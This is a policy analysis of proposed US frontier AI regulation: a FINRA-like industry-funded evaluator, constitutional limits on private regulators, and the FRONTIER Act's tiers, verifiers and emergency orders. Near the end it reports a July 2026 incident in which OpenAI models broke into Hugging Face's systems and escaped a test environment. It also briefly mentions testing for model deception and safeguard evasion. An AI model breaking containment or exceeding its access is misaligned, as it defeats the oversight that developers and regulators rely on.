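Some researchers will take less money for work they think is important. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000, well below what those companies pay. British salaries are generally lower than American ones, so these recruits give up less pay than they would in San Francisco. Still, the institute is the best evidence that a public body can compete for such people. It offered them a large budget, early access to models and a government that publicly valued their work. Of these, the American center could offer at most early access in 2026.

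Better pay rules would help, especially if Congress gave an agency its own authority to pay more instead of leaving it to compete for 800 posts. But agencies left 40 critical posts unused in 2025, which suggests that permission is not enough. The agency would also need money in its budget for higher salaries and managers willing to spend it.

The government can hire contractors faster and pay them more. Scale AI, a data company, has already written a test for the center called DualChem. It is meant to help agencies judge the risk from models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The drawback is that a contractor may have ties to a model developer. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A tester with such ties may do excellent work, but the government would need its own experts to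 check it, as with private audits.

A team of 50 could do this, with ten government experts for each of the five leading developers. It would cost about $17.5 million a year by IFP's figures. The $20 million in the House bill would cover that and leave a little for computing, though only 15 of the 50 could earn the bill's special pay rate.

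## The 2026 proposal for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

A private regulator could pay its testers far more than the civil service can, especially if AI companies funded it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration. Several rival AI executives liked the idea. Neither plan specifies who would control the board or what would happen when a company disputed a failed test. As of December 2026, no such body exists, and one with binding powers would need an act of Congress.

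### A summer of improvised reviews

The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs them to use a classified benchmark of cyber skills to decide which models to cover. A developer could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, a model that was very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside the review.

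Within weeks the administration went well beyond a voluntary review. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company that cannot check every customer's citizenship has little choice but to disable a model for everyone, and Anthropic disabled both for a time. OpenAI then made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal.

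Officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI that April. By early July the government was discussing voluntary standards with the companies, including benchmarks, timelines, and rules on who could use new models at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which cited the Financial Times.

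The administration finished the review framework on August 1, the last day the June order allowed. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 25 groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the text. Their complaint has some force even though the program is voluntary, because a startup about to release a powerful model could not know what the government would ask for, while its largest competitors could prepare.

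### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, but brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join it. Members fund it through fees on their revenue, trades and staff. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their books and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises this work.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it normally files the text with the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's powers over self-regulators in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps between what these bodies did and what the public needed.

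Suppose FINRA's examiners conclude that a broker misled clients. Enforcement staff file a complaint, and if the broker does not settle, a hearing panel decides the case. The panel normally consists of a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. It can fine, suspend or permanently bar the broker. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

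FINRA's board has ten seats for the industry and one for its chief executive, and public members fill the rest, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Thomas counted 12 public governors in July. A public governor cannot have a significant business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA's record as an enforcer is disputed. It can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that SLCG Economic Consulting found FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year of that power, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding lax supervision. In *Reforming FINRA*, a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) calls FINRA largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public and says it lacks the due process and transparency protections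 that people expect from a regulator.

Congress has also used private regulators for futures trading, electrical grid reliability, and horse racing. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as high salaries, industry funding, and faster rulemaking. But Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, his benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, while it has repeatedly created private bodies that set their own pay.

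### The plan Hassabis published

On July 14, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a "Standards Body" under federal supervision. The industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score for each. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and wherever its developer is based.
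2. At first, developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone may deploy it in the United States.
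5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The fourth step is premarket approval, which the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled out 11 days earlier. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory. If the board decided, companies with enough seats on it could keep the program voluntary indefinitely.

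Using benchmarks avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which can miss a small model with dangerous skills. Hassabis proposes updating the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writing new ones without the developers' help, so that companies could not train their models specifically to pass them. But he also wants the thresholds to keep pace with AI progress and would exempt every model below them. If the thresholds rose with the best models, a new model as dangerous as last year's best could escape review.

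Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasized the slowdown. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could violate antitrust law, and the essay does not address this. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination. Companies that simply wanted less competition could also take advantage of a broad exception, so the government would need to approve each slowdown and set an end date.

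### The plan inside the administration

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not seen it. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and technology companies tired of unpredictable demands. Both industries would help set the standards. The sources for all of this were anonymous, and the plan could still change.

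| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Bessent's plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Brokers that deal with the public | Nobody at first, then developers of frontier models | Unknown |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Unknown |
| Which agency supervises? | The SEC | Not specified | The SEC, in a role not yet defined |
| Who sits on the board? | A majority of public governors | Independent experts and open-source representatives, in unspecified proportions | Unknown |
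| What can it forbid? | It can suspend or expel a firm | Eventually, the release of a model that fails | Unknown |
| How does a company appeal? | To an internal council, the SEC and a court | Not specified | Unknown |

The SEC is a natural supervisor for FINRA because brokers sell securities, but its work has little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a hospital. Thomas credits the SEC with unmatched experience of overseeing private regulators but notes that it lacks technical expertise and the facilities for classified testing. He would instead build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing center. That would give the job to people with the technical expertise, but the center would need more money and a permanent director before it could do it.

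Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. But OpenAI's blueprint, published six weeks earlier, would have left the final decision on a release to the developer, while Hassabis would eventually make passing the tests compulsory. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, blamed the success of a new Chinese model partly on Americans who were pushing for government approval.

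### Five questions about the design

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the choice of a FINRA-style body "was never the hard part". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The article raises five questions whose answers would decide whether the body worked.

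#### Independence

The three compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by giving public governors a majority on its board. The three warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of their own and the board gradually stops putting the public first.

If a private body paid 150 testers $1 million a year each, it would need $150 million a year before buying any computing time. Five developers splitting this equally would each pay $30 million, or 0.15 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The companies could easily afford this, but a developer that could delay or withhold its fifth of the budget would have strong leverage over the people testing its models.

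Thomas would collect the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. If those sales came to $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise the same $150 million. No single developer could then threaten the budget, although Google and Microsoft both build models and sell computing power. He would also have the member companies elect the industry governors together instead of giving each company a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The industry could then keep out people it found partisan or ignorant, but it could also block a qualified critic.

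Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate defining "safe" from testing. Only neutral funders would pay for the definitions, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This is the better protection, because a lenient definition can make even an honestly run test useless. But the neutral funding would probably have to come from Congress or foundations, and Congress has so far given the existing testing center very little.

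#### National security

An AI evaluator would uncover information that a foreign army could use, which FINRA's examiners normally do not. Its early access to every leading developer's models would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If the intelligence agencies took charge of the evaluator to protect it, the public would learn little about its decisions. Without their involvement, however, it might miss dangers that only people with access to secret weapons data could recognize.

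Testing at the national laboratories, as Hassabis suggests, would help with both problems. Testers could also work on each developer's own computers, so the regulator would never hold several companies' models in one place. Neither arrangement would let outsiders check whether a classified test had been too easy.

#### Legitimacy

Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The American public may not trust it if it tests only for the risks that worry companies and security agencies and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A wider mandate would make the testing harder, and other regulators could handle most of these other issues.

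Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more hopeful about acceptance abroad. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier suggests that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government. They may, but they could prefer their own tests to either. Google's June white paper, as Thomas describes it, proposed that each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

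#### Access and talent

Evaluators now see a model only if the company agrees, usually under a nondisclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A voluntary standards body would also depend on the company's consent. A company could submit only the models it expected to pass, or show the body a version with different safeguards from the one it planned to sell. Compulsory membership would solve this if the law also gave the testers a right to see the final model and any models used only inside the company.

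To limit conflicts of interest from hiring within the industry, Thomas wants the regulator to have permanent staff who report to its board. People on loan from the companies would only help draft rules. He would also require each developer to name safety officers, who could hold a personal license from the regulator and report new risks directly to its board. An officer who approved a misleading evaluation could lose the license, which might make it easier to resist pressure from a manager to move quickly.

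#### Measurement

The science of testing frontier models is unsettled, and published results rarely include estimates of their uncertainty. The quarterly updates Hassabis proposes would keep the benchmarks current. Because models also change after testing, the body would have to specify which changes required a new test, and a developer that changed its models every few weeks would want few changes to require one.

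These problems matter less while the program is voluntary, because an unreliable test produces only a bad report. Once a model has to pass, the same test could keep a harmless product off the market or certify a dangerous one. This is a sound reason to start with voluntary reviews, as Hassabis proposes, provided that someone other than the companies decides when to make them mandatory.

### What financial self-regulation has shown

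Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objects to making a private body the center of AI regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, he accepts that self-regulatory organizations could do part of the work but "never the entire thing". He also warns against a system that locks in the advantages of a few companies and their investors at the public's expense.

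The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), supports that view. In the early 1990s NASD ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading stocks almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which the dealers collected from investors. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce its rules adequately and that dealers had undue influence over it.

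Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the prices were public. Outsiders would find it much harder to discover that an AI regulator had been lenient with its members, because the test results, the safeguards and sometimes the models themselves would be secret. A private AI regulator would therefore need a supervisor that could repeat some of its tests.

The Nasdaq case supports Steele's claim that a private regulator needs a strong public one behind it, because the SEC forced NASD to change. But the history does not show that a government agency would always do better. The SEC failed for years to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated complaints about him.

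The 1996 settlement required NASD to give the public and other outsiders a much larger role in running it. On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse part of that by approving a board with one or two more industry governors than public ones, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. The board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive. The smallest version would have seven industry governors and five public ones. The limit on consecutive service would rise from six years to nine, and industry governors could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

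FINRA argues it no longer has the conflict of interest that caused the scandal, because NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. It also says the change would bring in more expertise from firms of different sizes, and that professional staff, independent hearings and the SEC would still protect its judgment. The first argument is reasonable, but brokers still benefit from lenient rules on how they treat customers. The SEC published the proposal for comment on November 10, and FINRA is applying separately for relief from the 1996 settlement.

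The filing complicates the case for copying FINRA, because Thomas and Nguyen et al. both cite the public majority on its board as a defense against industry capture. Congress could write such a majority into an AI regulator's statute, so that neither the board nor its supervisor could later remove it.

### Whether a private body may hold this power

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the powers Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore help regulate an industry if it remains subordinate to a public agency.

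Litigation over horse racing shows that the legality of a private regulator can depend on how much control a government agency has over it. A 2020 law let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court struck down the law in November 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the content of the rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules, and in 2024 the court accepted that fix but objected to the authority's enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

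FINRA has had a similar difficulty with enforcement. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast internal process. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business, so a later victory would have come too late to save the firm.

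A private AI body might fail a model because the model can break into hospital networks, and the developer might appeal. If the decision takes effect immediately, a private body will have kept a product worth billions of dollars off the market before any government official has looked at the case. If it takes effect only after the government's review, the developer could release the model in the meantime and even publish its weights.

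Congress could avoid this by forbidding the release of any frontier model until the supervising agency had confirmed the result, with a deadline of perhaps ten days. The private body would then only advise. But the agency would need enough experts to be able to disagree with that advice, and a shortage of government experts was one of the main reasons for using a private body. It could manage with fewer, though, because it would review completed tests and could concentrate on the disputed ones.

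A private board also appeals to people who want the regulator protected from political interference. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the heads of almost any new agency, but Thomas argues that the president could not dismiss the directors of a private nonprofit. This protection is limited, because a private regulator has to answer to an agency to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. The president can dismiss that agency's heads, who could reject the regulator's rules or overturn its decisions.

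Thomas would limit the supervising agency's power to rewrite rules, require it to give reasons, and let companies challenge it in court. But a court might object to the scheme if those limits left the agency with too little control. Thomas also suggests the statute could name the first independent governors. If a court decided that they were federal officers, Congress would have had no right to appoint them.

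Other constitutional challenges concern how such bodies punish people. *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article on FINRA's enforcement, considers whether FINRA's officials need a constitutional appointment and whether the people FINRA accuses have a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. An AI regulator that mainly ordered further tests would face less risk from that ruling than one that relied on large fines.

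Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, an article for the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, goes further than the courts have by declaring FINRA itself unconstitutional. Frazier is more moderate. Frazier's abstract calls the government's lack of expertise and the slowness of federal rules "a serious argument" for giving private experts substantial authority, but says that advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the recurring failures of audited self-regulation. The cases so far suggest that Congress could create a lawful AI regulator of this kind, but that it would be less independent and somewhat slower than its supporters hope.

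### The plan in December

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. On September 3 the administration was still "reportedly considering" the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The conservative outlet, which had published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year earlier, now published one for copying it, partly on the grounds that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

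On October 4 Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Because he now runs the intelligence community, any plan from his task force might give the security agencies a larger role than Bessent's plan did. The task force could recommend a private regulator, but it could not require companies to join or make the regulator's rules legally binding.

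Thomas suggests a way to begin without a new statute. The president would use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust suits while they wrote testing guidelines. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow the guidelines. The plan would work only if Congress has renewed the act, and it would put little pressure on a company that sold nothing to the government.

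A small private experiment may start sooner. Like FINRA, stock exchanges are self-regulatory organizations, and the Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards, according to a December 1 press release in Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require companies to undergo an annual independent examination and report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards. An exchange's listing rules bind only the companies listed there, so an AI developer that disliked these standards could list its shares on another exchange.

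## The FRONTIER Act and a proposed Commerce Department office

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, federally licensed private firms would examine the largest AI developers under government supervision, and the commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency. On November 19, Trahan's office announced revisions that would give the work to a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Neither version has become law. Much of the bargaining has been over how far the bill should override state laws.

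### The Great American AI Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The draft ran to 269 pages in four parts, covering frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026) to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

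In return, the states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, Roll Call reported. They could not have enforced a law on how a company tests a model before release, for example, but they could still have regulated how people use a model, probably including chatbots in schools. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

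The draft lost support in both parties because of preemption. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The three-year limit was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the first state law of this kind, California's SB 53, was only about eight months old.

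### Three tiers of developers

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's Commerce Department provisions, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. The text, which Lori Trahan's office published as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

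| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register every year; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report quarterly on catastrophic risks from models used internally |
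| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to reach a higher tier. A startup that raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. If it also never released a model, it would be the kind of company outsiders already know least about, yet it would publish nothing, and the government would hear from it only after an incident.

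A Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. This is backwards for the compute threshold, because dangerous models need less computing as training becomes more efficient. The bill directs the official to take such advances into account but does not let the official lower the threshold in response.

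### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The auditor would check each year whether a developer had kept the promises in its safety framework. A verifier would decide whether those promises were good enough and report at least every six months. It would also review models that the developer uses only internally.

Verifiers would need a license from the Commerce Department, whereas the bill Anthropic circulated in October would not require evaluators to have one. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would also have a legal right to see unredacted records and the developer's systems.

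Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. But each developer would choose its own verifier, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient, as could Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The Government Accountability Office would report on the verifiers' independence every year, but developers would still hire the verifiers.

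Lawsuits would put little pressure on a careless verifier. It would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few firms would take the job. But with this immunity, the government's threat to revoke a license becomes almost the only penalty for bad work.

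The verifier's standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm. Suppose a model brings benefits of $6 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The verifier could accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, since 0.012 × $500 billion = $6 billion. If the benefits were ten times larger, it could accept 12 percent. Most people would find that far too high, and many of those at risk might never use the model.

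### An under secretary without an office

The July bill would give most of the government's routine work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. An article on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no budget, and the fees developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them.

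The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the conditions for licensing verifiers, and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. All three sets of rules would have to go through notice and comment, which often takes years. Hiring a federal employee takes, on average, more than half of the 180 days.

The US attorney general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order them to comply. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and bring similar suits, although a federal suit over the same violation would take priority. This state role restores an idea from Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework. The fine for failing to register is much lower, at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion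 on AI.

The bill's most important omission is a general duty to fix the weaknesses a verifier finds. A developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about a weakness, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the response. If the verifier found it inadequate, the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary, but the bill would require nothing more of the developer. The government could still sue a developer that had broken its own framework. If the framework was too weak, the main remedy would be an emergency order.

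### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
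3. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it by making a fresh finding of danger.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

No court could review the provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore lose its main product for more than a month before a judge looked at the evidence. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would instead have to persuade a court first.

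The legal test is also easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can come later. A model that might help someone make a pathogen next year could qualify, although a court might interpret "imminent" more strictly.

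Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring 10 years in prison. Unless the secretary chose otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade a ban by distilling the model into a new one.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would make it harder for the government to repeat its use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. It would not rule that out, because officials could argue that they were worried about foreign access rather than catastrophe.

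### What the November revisions would change

According to the summary that Trahan's office released on November 19, a Senate-confirmed official would lead the Office of AI Security. The government would assign evaluators to developers, and the office could order a developer to correct a problem. States could keep laws stronger than the federal ones.

Having the government assign verifiers would address the worst weakness of the July bill, which let developers choose a lenient one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a partial version of this change in August. The office would also have more work, because its staff would have to know which evaluators were competent to examine which models.

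Corrective orders would give a regulator an option between a critical report and an emergency shutdown. They are probably the most useful addition, because a regulator will find many more safeguards that need repair than models it has to stop.

Senate confirmation would give the head of the office more standing and give Congress a say in the choice. It could also leave the post empty for months, as has happened at CAISI even though its head does not need Senate confirmation.

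### One incident under both versions

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican cosponsor, said that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week. In a statement released by Lori Trahan's office, she argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

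If the July bill had been fully in force by then, OpenAI would have been in the top tier. According to another LessWrong article, *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident, including loss of control, require no harm. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the escape even if the models had damaged nothing. The June draft would have given it 15 days to do so.

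| Latest day | What happens under the July bill |
|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI has good reason to believe that it lost control of a model |
| 3 | It reports the incident to the under secretary, and interested state attorneys general get the report |
| 10 | Its verifier concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds (an assumed date) |
| 17 | The verifier sends a new report to OpenAI and the under secretary |
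| 24 | OpenAI describes its repairs |
| 31 | The verifier judges whether they are adequate |
| 38 | OpenAI sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the under secretary |

If the verifier found the repairs inadequate, the under secretary could require another assessment but could not order better containment. The secretary could issue an emergency order only by arguing that the next escape might cause a catastrophe, such as one in a hospital network. That argument is plausible, but a cautious official might hesitate to shut down a valuable model over a break-in that fell far short of the bill's thresholds.

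Under the November revisions, the office could tell OpenAI to repair its test environment without claiming that disaster was near. The government, not OpenAI, would also assign the evaluator that judges the repairs.

Houchin's concern about secrecy would remain under the July text. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment, but the bill does not require it to publish the special report that follows an incident. The under secretary's yearly report to Congress would describe incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form. If the developer did not disclose an incident itself, the public might have to wait up to six months for the next regular assessment, which the developer could redact.

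The bill also has no specific rule on how to contain a model during testing. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another cosponsor, wanted to add one, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Whether this would be a new agency

Trahan's office would be part of an existing department, so lawmakers who oppose a new AI agency might accept it. It would still have the powers of a regulator. The table compares the July bill with the list of powers at the start.

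| Power | In the July bill |
|---|---|
| Registration and disclosure | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes |
| Audits | Yes, by private auditors and verifiers |
| Binding standards | For the contents of a safety framework, but not for how a model performs |
| Licensing | Of verifiers, but not of models or developers |
| Orders to stop | Yes, from the commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model without a current registration, and would penalize violations. This is a registration requirement rather than a license, because the bill sets no grounds on which the under secretary could refuse a complete filing.

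With the added power to issue corrective orders, the office would in effect be a new agency inside the Commerce Department. Its placement there matters less than it may seem, since the Food and Drug Administration is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Department of Transportation. By contrast, the House Science Committee's CAISI bill would give that center no enforcement power.

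The office would still lack some features of a separate agency. Under the July text, the commerce secretary must consult the under secretary about an emergency order but may ignore the advice. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, lacking a head with a single mission is probably a bigger loss than lacking independence from the president.

### Objections from the industry

Some in the industry objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft, the Washington Examiner reported. Companies have good reason to worry about showing their most valuable secrets to an outside firm. The July bill lets a developer keep auditors on its premises, restrict their notes, and remove trade secrets from anything the developer publishes. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the bill on other grounds, saying it would affect only the "handful of companies" that build the most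 powerful models, not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The November revisions raise a harder problem for the companies, many of which supported a federal law to avoid following different rules in different states. If stronger state laws survive, a developer could face both federal evaluators and state requirements.

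So far the rules have differed little. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the technology policy group FPF, found that the June draft's requirements for safety frameworks closely tracked the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what the industry already did had passed. Companies can fairly reply that states may become stricter, particularly after a disaster.

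### Preemption as a bargaining point

The July bill overrides fewer state laws than the June draft but has no expiry date. It covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI, and apply general laws that do not single out developers.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office states that the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill's text is less clear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations", and "new" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, or any that go beyond the federal law. Under the first reading, the clause would not override the three existing laws. Courts would have to decide which meaning applies unless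 Congress clarified it.

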